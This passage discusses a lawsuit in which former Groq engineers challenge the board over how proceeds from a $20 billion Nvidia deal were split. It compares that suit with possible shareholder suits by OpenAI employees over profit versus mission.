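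Former Groq engineers suing the company's board allege that about $17 billion went to Groq as a license fee, which created a tax bill, while about $3 billion of Nvidia stock units went to certain executives and employees. They say this left the other stockholders with an empty shell. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, describes the central accusation as the board keeping billions from other shareholders. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought substantial value to its investors and employees.

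Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* describes the plaintiffs as former stockholders who object that the board held no stockholder vote and did not try to get the best price. If they no longer hold shares, they will need direct claims, because a former stockholder normally can't sue derivatively.

The Groq complaint concerns money that allegedly went to insiders, a much more familiar claim than one over a charity's mission. Its plaintiffs are engineers, not large investment funds. OpenAI's employees could bring a similar suit today if the Foundation or a director took a private benefit. Most of them could not sue over the balance between profit and mission until OpenAI lists its shares, when anyone still holding at least $2 million of stock would meet the ownership threshold for such a suit.
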